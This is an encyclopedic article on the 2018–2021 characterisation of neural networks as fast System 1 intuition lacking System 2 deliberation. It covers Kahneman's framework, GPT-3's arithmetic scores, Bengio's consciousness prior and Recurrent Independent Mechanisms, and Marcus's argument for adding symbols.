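# Early diagnoses of neural networks as fast intuition without deliberate reasoning, 2018–2021

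## System 1, System 2 and the language models of 2018–2021

Between 2018 and 2021, many artificial intelligence researchers described neural networks as having something like human intuition but lacking deliberate reasoning. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are tuned during training until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. By 2018 such networks could recognise faces, transcribe speech and translate between languages, much as a person recognises a friend, at once and without steps that anyone could point to. They did much worse on problems that a person solves by stopping to think. Researchers described this contrast with two terms from psychology, System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, step-by-step thinking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio popularised the terms in the field with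 a keynote lecture in 2019. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose book had made them famous, also considered deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) closer to System 1.

Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had made much the same distinction without drawing on psychology. He wrote in an article for Harvard Business School Publishing (2016) that AI can probably automate any mental task that a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. Fortune (2017) repeated the rule two months later. Ng called the rule highly imperfect in a talk, but he also extended it to the work of a security guard who watches a video feed for hours. He thought AI could take over much of this work because it is largely a series of one-second judgements. One of the later disputes was over whether reasoning is also a series of such judgements.

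### Kahneman's two systems

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Kahneman* episode, Kahneman explained the distinction with two arithmetic problems. The answer to "2 + 2" comes to mind immediately, whereas "27 × 14" brings to mind only a procedure. Carrying it out takes time and effort and fills short-term memory, so the person can do little else meanwhile. *Of 2 Minds*, Scientific American's reprint of the opening chapter of Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, uses 17 × 24 for the same purpose. Before calculating, readers have an intuitive sense of the result's size, so 12,609 and 123 look wrong at a glance. But 568 does not, and readers need the slow procedure to find the exact answer, 408.

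System 1 includes learned skills, as Kahneman told an interviewer who had taken it for instinct. Driving and speaking, for example, become automatic with enough practice, and the first moves that occur to a very good chess player are strong. System 1 also includes language, since speakers do not choose every word deliberately, and a model of the world good enough to anticipate what will happen next. By this account, a machine could write fluent prose, play decent chess and predict events well without any System 2.

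System 2 covers more than reasoning. Kahneman's examples include checking a complex logical argument and filling out a tax form, but also bracing for a starter's gun, looking for a woman with white hair, and walking faster than feels natural. These activities all need attention and suffer when attention goes elsewhere, which is why Kahneman advises against working out 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic. AI researchers were mostly interested in one part of System 2, deliberation in the sense of working through intermediate steps before answering.

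Kahneman did not think the brain has two such parts. In the interview he preferred to call System 1 a "family of activities", and in the book he called both systems "fictitious characters". He kept them because people follow a sentence more easily when its subject is an agent. For example, "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand for the observation that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and widens the pupils.

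He took the labels from two other psychologists, Stanovich and West. In *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), they asked why people of higher measured ability avoid some well-known errors but not others. In one test, they described Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, to 150 people and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. About 81% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Those who made the mistake had scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admission test. Stanovich and West conjectured that ability matters most when a quick reading of the description suggests one answer and a rule gives another. They gathered the properties that several earlier theories had listed for these two sources of answers into two columns,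 labelled System 1 and System 2, though they acknowledged that the theories did not match in every detail.

The pooling drew criticism. If automatic, unconscious, quick and effortless processes are a single kind, these features should occur together. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Keren and Schul doubted that they do. They also thought the two-system theories were unclear and lacked sufficient evidence. Evans and Stanovich (2013) replied with a narrower claim. They defined Type 1 processes as autonomous and Type 2 processes as those that draw on working memory, the small store in which a person keeps one partial result while working out the next. Type 2 processes are usually slow, but slowness does not define them. For machines, whether a program keeps and uses intermediate results is a better test than speed, since even a pocket calculator multiplies faster than a person.

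AI researchers knew they were using the terms loosely. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), written by a group mostly from IBM, drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that work with explicit symbols and rules. The paper added that machine learning lacked some features of human System 1, such as common sense and a basic grasp of cause and effect, so even crediting neural networks with intuition overstated their abilities.

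### How a language model writes

Much of the argument came to turn on language models. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple routine then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the model builds up the probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from one prediction after another:

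P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each factor costs one run through the network, and in the models of this period the run was the same length whatever the text was about. Every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore performs about 350 billion elementary operations per token (somewhat more when the preceding text is long), and it spends as much on the word "the" in a shopping list as on the answer to a hard sum. A person can decide to give 27 × 14 another half minute. The model had no such option within a token.

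Once a token is in the text, the model treats it as given and continues from there. It can write a correction later, but it does not draft an answer, review it and replace it before anyone sees it. This looked very much like System 1 when compared with Kahneman's description of speech, in which the words simply come out.

OpenAI, the American AI company, built the two models that most of the argument was about. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Its only training task was to predict the next word from all the words before it. It could still produce a page or more of coherent prose, and it could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks. On familiar topics, about half of its samples were reasonable. It also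 repeated itself, changed the subject without warning, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. That last failing is hard to place, because a person knows without deliberating that fire does not burn under water, and in Kahneman's scheme such knowledge belongs to System 1. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released a series of increasingly large versions. Once it released the full model, outside researchers could run their own experiments on it.

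GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its developers tested it entirely through text prompts, which the model continues. A prompt may contain only the task, or it may give a few solved cases, such as "48 + 76 = 124" and "31 + 25 = 56", before the unsolved one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual names: zero-shot for a prompt with no solved examples, one-shot for one, and few-shot for several. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so anything it learns from the examples comes from the prompt alone. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

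### 27 × 14, at once and in steps

Suppose a language model has to complete the prompt "27 × 14 =". It has one run through the network to produce 378, or three if it writes the number digit by digit, and everything a person would do on paper has to happen inside those runs. Writing from left to right makes this harder, because the model has to produce the leading 3 first, while the school method starts with the last digit (7 × 4 is 28, so the product ends in 8) and reaches the 3 only at the end, after any carrying.

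Now suppose that the model writes the working out:

27 × 10 = 270, 27 × 4 = 108, 270 + 108 = 378

That makes 17 tokens if every number, sign and comma counts as one, so a model of GPT-3's size performs about 6 trillion operations on the problem instead of 350 billion. The extra computation probably helps less than having 270 and 108 already in the text when the model reaches the final sum, because it then only has to add them. The text serves as working memory, which Evans and Stanovich require of a Type 2 process, although the model produces each token as quickly as before. The weakness is that mistakes persist, so a model that writes 98 for 27 × 4 will add correctly and get 368.

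OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 come from answers of the immediate kind. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces them, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | No solved examples | Several solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
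| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 9.75 | 21.3 |

GPT-3's addition went from perfect to poor as the numbers got longer and required more carrying. It got two-digit multiplication, Kahneman's own example of slow thinking, right only 29% of the time. The bottom row is the most telling because its problems, such as 3 + (7 × 5), contain only easy steps, yet GPT-3 failed almost four in five of them when it had to do one operation and then the other within a single answer. Writing out the steps might have helped. For a product as small as 27 × 14, the last step is a three-digit addition, which GPT-3 got right 80% of the time. If it always got the two partial products right, the written-out method would also succeed about 80% of the time.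 That is only a rough ceiling, and larger products would end in a four-digit addition, where GPT-3 was much weaker.

These scores may have causes other than missing steps. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments, lists two. A model's fixed vocabulary splits long numbers into tokens unpredictably, so the digits do not line up, and accuracy is higher for numbers that occur more often in ordinary text. GPT-3 may get 12345678 + 87654321 right simply because people often type it. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) tested a version of GPT-2 further trained to break numbers into digits before calculating. This much smaller model did very well at four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, where GPT-3 had done badly, but less well at multiplication, which seems harder to fix. A good part of GPT-3's trouble with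 long additions may therefore have come from how it received the numbers. But breaking a number into digits is itself a written intermediate step, and the model had been trained specifically on arithmetic, so the result does not cleanly separate the two explanations.

A later test showed the difference between estimating and calculating. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024), two versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, had to give the product of 592 × 392 immediately. The answer is 232,064. Both versions confidently produced the leading 2, which a person cannot see at a glance, but gave the final 4 in only about 20% of samples, although it requires only 2 × 2. A model running the school algorithm would be unlikely to fail this way. The models' behavior resembles that of Kahneman's reader, who has glanced at 17 × 24 and knows roughly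 how big the answer should be.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) calls current language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text token by token and can write out a chain of reasoning. He reserves System 1 for smaller models that return a decision in one or a few runs. A few years earlier, token-by-token writing had been a reason to classify language models as System 1. Both classifications are defensible, because System 1 describes how a model produces a single token and System 2 describes what it can do over thousands of them.

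In 2020 that second possibility was still mostly a hope, and people who agreed that something was missing disagreed about how to supply it. Bengio wanted to extend neural networks themselves, while others wanted to combine them with symbols or programs. Some expected larger models and better prompts to be enough, and some proposed building slow reasoning from many fast judgements, much as Ng had broken down the security guard's job. They also disagreed about what machines would gain from deliberation. Booch and colleagues hoped that capabilities modelled on human thinking would bring adaptability, generalisation, common sense and causal reasoning. None of these obviously follows from being able to multiply 27 by 14, so a person could expect machines to deliberate soon but gain little from it, or think deliberation very hard to achieve but enormously useful.

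## Bengio's proposal to extend deep learning from intuition to reasoning

At the machine learning conference NeurIPS on 11 December 2019, Yoshua Bengio described how he thought neural networks could acquire System 2. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He expected System 2 abilities to come from deep learning itself. His slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), listed "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2.

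Bengio's division between the two systems differs slightly from Kahneman's. Bengio called System 1 non-linguistic and put language in System 2, along with logic, planning and reasoning, whereas Kahneman counted ordinary speech as System 1. GPT-2 fits Kahneman's division better, because it wrote fluently but reasoned badly. Bengio also equated System 2 with conscious thought and took many of his ideas for machines from theories of consciousness.

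The aspect of conscious thought that most interested Bengio was its use in unfamiliar situations. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), he asked the audience to imagine driving through a neighbourhood they knew well, where they would have enough attention left for a conversation. In a strange town, they would have to read the signs and think about each turn. Coping with the strange town is an example of out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well in situations that differ systematically from the training data. Bengio thought people did this by recombining things they already knew. One of his examples was a person escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest, a combination that might never occur in a lifetime of ordinary driving.

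### Why not a bigger network, and why not rules?

Bengio began by disputing the view that deep learning only needs more data, larger models and faster computers, which he summed up as "just get a bigger brain". He objected in his slides that networks needed far more examples than people do, relied on labels that people had to supply, and made stupid errors. TechTalks illustrated the first objection with OpenAI's networks for the video game Dota, which needed 45,000 years' worth of play before they beat the world champions.

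These complaints were fair for most systems of 2019, but they applied unevenly to language models. GPT-2 had learned from ordinary web pages without human labels. Six months after the lecture, GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still made stupid errors.

Bengio also had a more theoretical objection, which concerned standard learning theory's assumption that test cases come from the same source as training cases. Engineers help make this true by shuffling their data before splitting it into training and test sets, but Bengio told the audience that shuffling destroys information about how the world changes. Without the assumption, good results on old data imply nothing about new situations, so a learner needs some other assumption. He returned to this in New York in February 2020,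 in *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (Bengio, 2020), where he cited the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The dispute was over whether a larger network of the existing kind already has a good enough bias, which the theorem doesn't settle.

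One obvious alternative was symbolic AI, which had handled logic and planning for decades. Bengio wanted three things from it: the ability to combine known concepts in new ways, knowledge divided into small exchangeable pieces, and variables that can stand for one object now and another later. He rejected the rest for five reasons:

- Symbolic systems don't learn efficiently on a large scale. People have to write many of the rules by hand.
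- Their symbols lack grounding in perception and action. A program can store a rule about balls without any means of recognising one.
- They don't use distributed representations, in which a pattern of many numbers stands for each concept. Similar concepts get similar patterns, so what a network learns about Tuesday carries over to Thursday.
- They search through too many possibilities. Bengio wanted a trained System 1 to suggest which ones were worth trying.
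- They deal poorly with uncertainty.

Bengio rejected a listener's description of his plan as a hybrid of the two traditions. He had given the writer Martin Ford a short version of his reasoning in 2018, pointing out that the brain is "all neural networks". That is a good argument that some neural network can reason, but it doesn't show whether engineers can find the right one, or whether adding a conventional program would let them achieve reasoning sooner.

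### Attention and the workspace

The central component of Bengio's plan was attention, a method by which a network selects a few items to work with. Each item has a key, a list of numbers that works rather like a name, and a value, which holds its content. The part of the network that wants information produces a query. It compares the query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

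result = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of item i, and d is the number of entries in a key. If three items have matching scores of 4, 1 and 1, their weights are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the result is mostly the first item's value. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so the network can learn which items to attend to through ordinary training.

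In a plain network, each unit always receives input from the same other units. Attention selects a unit's inputs each time, and if the key is sent along with the value, the receiving unit also gets information about what the value represents. Bengio compared this to the way a program refers to a variable by name, and proposed it as a way to have variables without symbolic AI.

Attention, the central component of Bengio's plan, was already very successful. Bengio had helped introduce it in machine translation, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built on the transformer, a type of network that depends on it. These language models lacked a bottleneck, however, because a transformer lets each position in a text use information from all the earlier ones at every layer, with many such operations running in parallel.

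Bengio took the idea of a bottleneck from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly unconsciously. They compete for a small shared workspace, and the information from the one that wins is sent to all the others. A later lecture, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2021), used driving as an example. One process follows the lines on the road and another turns the wheel. If a third detects a child in the street, its alert takes over the workspace and interrupts the driving routine.

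### The consciousness prior

Two years before the keynote, Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, had turned this into a design for a learning machine. By consciousness he meant only a person's awareness of something at a given moment, and he set aside the question of what experience feels like. The machine has two internal states:

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

At time t the machine observes sₜ, and a network F combines sₜ with the previous state hₜ₋₁ to give hₜ. This unconscious state is very large, and Bengio compared it to the content of almost the whole brain. A second network, C, then uses attention to pick a few elements of hₜ, which form the conscious state cₜ, a thought. The choice depends on the previous thought, so one thought can lead to another. It also depends on random noise zₜ, so the machine can explore different interpretations or plans. Bengio thought reasoning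 was basically a sequence of such conscious states.

A thought in this design can be a prediction. Another network, the verifier, compares an earlier thought with the present state and estimates whether it has come true. If a pile of blocks sits near the edge of a table, predicting every pixel of the next few seconds is hopeless because the blocks could land in many ways, but "the pile will fall off" may be easy to predict and useful to know. Training a network to make many short, checkable predictions like this should push it towards concepts such as "pile" and "fall". That pressure is the "prior" in the title, which means an assumption that a learner brings to its data.

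Bengio himself pointed out that a machine rewarded for correct predictions will choose to think about trivially predictable things. His equations describe how a machine might hold a thought, but he left open how it would learn which thoughts are worth having, which is arguably the harder part of deliberation. He suggested that the rewards an agent earns by acting might eventually teach it this. He reported no experiments and recommended starting with toy problems.

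### The sparse factor graph

Why would evolution give people such a narrow workspace? Bengio's answer in both lectures was that the facts people reason about involve few variables at a time. In mathematical terms, he assumed that a sparse factor graph describes the high-level variables. Call these variables v₁ to vₙ. Their joint distribution gives a probability for every combination of their values, and Bengio assumed that it is a product of many small factors:

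P(v₁, …, vₙ) = (1/Z) × f₁(v in S₁) × f₂(v in S₂) × … × fₘ(v in Sₘ)

Each factor f depends only on the variables in its own set S, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Sparse" means that every set is small. A complete table for 20 yes-or-no variables would need 2²⁰ entries, which is more than a million. Twenty factors of three variables each would need only 20 × 8 = 160 entries.

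Bengio's example was the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". In the 2021 lecture he drew the variables: whether the hand is holding the ball, where the ball is now, whether the person drops it, and where the ball is a moment later. Two mechanisms connect them. While nobody drops the ball, its next position follows from its present one by inertia. When the person drops it, the other mechanism applies and the ball falls. The ball's colour and the day of the week are irrelevant. The mechanism also applies to other objects. Bengio replaced the ball with a phone and then with a "ZOG", an invented object, and a listener who has never heard of a ZOG still expects it to fall.

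Much earlier research had tried to find high-level variables that were statistically independent of one another. Bengio considered that a mistake. A ball and a hand, for example, are not independent, since a ball in a hand moves with it. He wanted the variables to have few but strong connections. This works for concepts but not for pixels, because three pixels of a photograph rarely help predict a fourth that isn't right beside them. A network would therefore have to discover the concepts before it could benefit from the sparsity.

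The evidence for the sparsity assumption came mostly from language, since a sentence relates only a few concepts and can still make a strong prediction. But sentences may be short because listeners fill in the rest. "If I drop the ball, it will fall" is false on a space station or if the ball hangs from a string, but speakers don't mention these exceptions because listeners already assume they don't apply. Bengio allowed for something like this by leaving much knowledge in System 1, where it need not be sparse. If people reason mostly with that knowledge, though, the sparse part may explain less of human reasoning than the ball example suggests.

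### Why local changes should be easy to learn

Bengio also assumed that most changes in the world begin with one or a few variables, because they result from actions and an action happens in one place at one time. This assumption depends on describing changes in terms of concepts, since putting on sunglasses is a single change at that level but alters nearly every pixel a person sees.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, worked this out for two variables, a cause A and its effect B. A model can express their joint distribution in either order:

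P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Both versions describe the original data equally well, but they differ once something changes. The paper's example was rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a commuter has an umbrella open on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then a wetter season begins, with rain on 60% of days, and the commuter's habits stay the same.

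| Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Cause first* | | |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Umbrella, if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Umbrella, if it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Effect first* | | |
| Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Rain, if the umbrella is open | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Rain, if it is closed | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The model that stores the cause first has to relearn one number, and the other has to relearn three. If each variable has 10 possible values, the distribution of A has 9 free parameters, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. The distribution of B given A has 9 for each value of A, or 90 in total. If only A's distribution changes, the correct model relearns 9 parameters. The reversed model may have to relearn all 99, because P(B) and P(A | B) both depend on how common each value of A is. Relearning fewer parameters generally takes fewer examples, so the correct model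 should recover sooner.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in simulations, generating 100 sets of training conditions and changing each in 100 ways, for 10,000 runs in all. The correct model adapted faster, and its lead was largest during the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data the two models did equally well, as expected. The advantage also depends on what changes. If the link between A and B changes completely while A stays the same, the correct model has almost as many parameters to relearn as the other model (90 against 99).

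The paper then used speed of adaptation to discover causes. The learner starts out uncertain whether A causes B or B causes A. Each time the conditions change, it gives more weight to whichever model predicts the new data better, without needing information about what changed. In February 2020 Bengio reported that a related method, by Ke and colleagues, had recovered small networks of causes perfectly after enough changes.

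These results support the reasoning about parameters well, but they are far from showing that a machine could drive in an unfamiliar town. The data were synthetic, and in the main experiment the researchers gave the learner the variables A and B directly. A learner with a camera would receive only pixels and would have to find variables such as "rain" and "umbrella" in them. The researchers also tried a version in which the learner had to recover A and B from a mixture. Bengio described it in 2021 as the simplest possible scenario, since the mixture was just a rotation.

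### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

To test a larger part of the plan, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built a new kind of network. Bengio was one of the paper's senior authors. A conventional recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single memory after each. The new design, RIMs for short, divides the memory among several modules, typically six, and each module has its own parameters. For every new item the network goes through four stages:

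1. Each module produces a query and compares it with the input. It can also attend to a blank item, which means that the input doesn't concern it.
2. The modules with the least attention on the blank become active, for example four out of six.
3. Each active module updates its own memory. The inactive ones keep theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules use attention to read from all the others, including the inactive ones.

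The design suits a world in which most things behave independently and only sometimes interact, like balls that bounce around a box and occasionally collide.

In one test, the network read a short string of characters followed by a run of blanks, then had to reproduce the string. All the networks learned to do this with 50 blanks, and the researchers then tested them with 200. In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. The researchers trained them on images of 14 × 14 pixels and tested them on larger ones. The table compares RIMs with the LSTM (the standard recurrent network), the Relational Memory Core (which also uses attention) and the transformer. The copying column shows the error, where 0 is perfect, and the other columns show the percentage of digits recognised.

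| Network | Copying error, 200 blanks | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 0.00 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| LSTM, same memory size | 3.56 | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational Memory Core | 0.13 | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

RIMs did best wherever the test differed much from training, though 38% on the largest digits is still poor. Their copying result is impressive compared with the LSTM's, but less so compared with that of the Relational Memory Core, which was close to perfect. The digit results were also sensitive to the number of active modules. Accuracy at 19 × 19 was 73.4% with four modules active, 43.1% with five, and 56.2% with all six. The result with five was below that of every other network in this table. Each figure is an average over only three trials, so some of these differences may be due to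 chance.

The researchers also trained networks to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested them with six to eight. RIMs predicted better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size barely narrowed the gap. In a simple grid world, an agent had to fetch an object while ignoring others. The agent with RIMs did this perfectly among familiar distractions and clearly outperformed the LSTM among new ones. Across the full set of Atari video games, replacing an LSTM with RIMs greatly improved the scores overall. Much of that gain disappeared when the modules no longer competed for input, which suggests that selecting modules contributed to the improvement.

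In the 2021 lecture, Bengio presented a version of RIMs with a shared workspace, which was closer to Baars's theory. An agent using this version found a green square in unfamiliar four-room mazes 96% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary RIMs and 62% for an LSTM.

Goyal and colleagues said they were not trying to beat highly optimised systems. Their evidence favours modules when parts of the world change separately, but it has little bearing on deliberation. Recognising a digit and dodging an alien in a video game are System 1 tasks for a person, and RIMs take one step per input however hard the problem is, just as GPT-3 makes one run per token. The experiments tested whether networks that didn't deliberate could cope with change, which was one benefit that Bengio expected from System 2.

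### Could more data replace the missing biases?

GPT-3 came out after the keynote and before the fullest statement of the plan, Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). They saw the history of deep learning as a series of successful inductive biases, or assumptions built into a network. Convolutional networks, for example, are designed on the assumption that an object looks the same anywhere in an image, so they don't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each position. Goyal and Bengio proposed adding assumptions about conscious thought, and the table lists the main ones. The last two rows follow the paper's 2022 revision, although Bengio had already listed both assumptions in February 2020.

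| Assumption | What it asks of a network |
|---|---|
| People can put the variables they reason with into words | Its most abstract states should translate easily into sentences |
| These variables are causes and effects, and knowledge about them is modular | A change in one mechanism should leave the others alone |
| Most changes start with one or a few variables | It should adapt from a few examples |
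| Some features of the world are stable and others are not | It should learn the stable ones slowly and the others quickly |
| Each piece of knowledge involves few variables | It should reason about a few things at a time |
| One rule applies to many objects | It should use the same knowledge for a ball and a phone |
| Short chains of events connect causes to their effects | It should link distant events directly, without replaying everything between them |

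In the paper's first version, from November 2020, Goyal and Bengio cited GPT-3 when they called larger and more diverse datasets "important but insufficient without good architectural inductive biases". But they also described such biases as "training data in disguise". For example, a network designed to recognize a cat the same way anywhere in an image needs fewer pictures of cats, while a network without that bias can compensate with more pictures. Goyal and Bengio therefore accepted that the advantage of a good bias may be smaller on very large datasets.

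That was a considerable concession, since OpenAI was training on very large datasets and planning to use larger ones. Goyal and Bengio replied, in effect, that a network will have few examples of a new situation however much data it has already seen, so researchers should test biases in new situations. They also argued that some combinations have zero probability in the training data, so even an infinite amount of the same data would never contain them. This is correct for a fixed source of data, but a company can also broaden the source, and fewer combinations will be new to a model trained on science fiction, car manuals and accident reports. How far that could go was an empirical question that nobody had answered in 2020. The first version of the paper described Goyal and Bengio's biases as "not yet integrated" into the best systems, and the revision described them as not yet "sufficiently"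 integrated.

### The joint article of 2021

In July 2021 the Turing Award winners Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) set out a common position in *Deep Learning for AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. They agreed that scale had worked. GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, and they expected still larger systems to improve a lot. But they held that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". It needed too many labels or trials, adapted badly to change, and did best at System 1 tasks. Work on System 2 tasks was "still in its infancy". They named RIMs and transformers as first steps towards recombining old knowledge in new situations, so they counted GPT-3's architecture as part of the solution, though they doubted that its size would be enough.

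Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had different ideas about what deep learning was missing. When they shared a stage in New York in February 2020, each approached its limits from a different angle, according to *Meeting of the Minds*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their joint article doesn't identify who wrote which part, but the research it cites gives a fair indication. The passages on learning from unlabeled video draw on LeCun's work. They discuss how people learn so much about the world just by watching it, and propose training a network to judge whether a continuation of a video is plausible. The passages on "capsules", groups of neurons that represent an object together with its position, and on "fast weights", connections that change quickly and serve as short-term memory, draw on Hinton's work. The parts on causes, inductive biases and conscious reasoning closely follow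 Bengio's lectures.

Much of what LeCun and Hinton wanted belongs to System 1 by Kahneman's definitions, since people effortlessly see objects and expect a dropped cup to fall. Fast weights are the exception because, according to the article, they would let a network interrupt one computation, carry out another and return to the first. Of the three, Bengio was the one who focused on System 2. He was still doing so at the IJCAI conference that August, where he spoke about bringing agency and causality into deep learning so that it would generalise better, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021).

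The article took the same position on symbolic AI as Bengio had in Vancouver. It agreed with the goals of symbolic AI, such as reasoning in steps and manipulating abstract variables, but proposed to reach them with networks that compute with continuous numbers throughout. The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021) took this to mean that neural networks would overcome their shortcomings without help from symbolic AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had debated Bengio in Montreal less than two weeks after the keynote, thought neural networks would need help from symbolic AI.

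## The case for adding symbols or programs to neural networks

Marcus's argument for symbols starts with a task that needs no deliberation, copying a number. Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University, first made the argument in 1998 and restated it about two months after his debate with Bengio, in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). A network learns from four binary numbers, 0010, 0100, 1000 and 1010, and each time the correct output is the number itself. Then it receives new numbers:

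| New input | Typical human answer | Typical network answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which each layer of units passes its output to the next. It copies new even numbers correctly but ends every odd number with a 0. Marcus had found that adding layers or making them larger made no difference.

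The way such networks learn explains the mistake. Training changes each connection according to a rule of this form:

change = −(learning rate) × (error at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the unit that carries it has an activity of 0, and its connections never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0, so its output unit learns to give 0 whatever the input. The other output units learn to copy, but each output unit has its own connections, so what they learn doesn't carry over to the last one.

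The network's rule, "copy the first three digits, then write 0", fits the four examples just as well as "output = input". People prefer the second rule because they assume that all the digits work alike, which is an inductive bias in Bengio's sense. Engineers could build in this assumption by making the network use the same connections for every digit, much as a convolutional network does for every part of an image. Marcus accepted that this puzzle had many fixes and used it because it was simple, but he thought the underlying problem was widespread. For example, one recent system had learned to add up ones correctly as far as a total of 6, but failed from 7 onwards.

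Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because programmers write it using variables. In y = x + 2, x is a variable, 3 is an instance that x can be bound to, and addition is an operation that works on whatever x is bound to, including numbers nobody has ever tried. Marcus used the term "symbol manipulation" for this combination of variables, instances, bindings and operations.

Deliberate calculation needs general rules because each step has to work on whatever the previous step produced. The school method of multiplication, for example, works for 83 × 46 as well as for 27 × 14. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) gave the example of learning what an ancestor is from a few family relationships. Two rules are enough: a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. Applying the second rule repeatedly traces a family back any number of generations. A network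 that has only seen chains of three generations may have learned something that fails at four.

It is less clear that variables belong to System 2. Marcus's favourite evidence that people use them was a 1999 study in which he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had heard patterns like "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Babies of that age presumably don't deliberate much. Kahneman, however, associated symbols with slow thinking. At the AAAI conference in February 2020 he said that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols", and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who had worked on combining networks with logic for two decades, took this as support. If Marcus was right about the babies, the networks of the time also lacked part of System 1, and letting them work in steps would not have been enough.

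### Marcus's four steps

Marcus wanted what he called robust AI, which could apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult. Current systems were often right, but nobody could predict when they would be wrong. GPT-2 was one of his main examples. His remedy had four parts:

1. A hybrid architecture would combine learning from large amounts of data with operations over variables.
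2. The system would have a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. It would learn most of this, but would start with a basic framework for time, space and causality.
3. It would reason from this knowledge. Instead of memorising that Plato was mortal and Aristotle was mortal, it would learn that people are mortal and work out the rest.
4. It would keep a cognitive model of each situation, which is a record of the people and things involved, their properties, and what has happened to them. If someone puts two books on an empty shelf and then adds another, the model should now contain three books.

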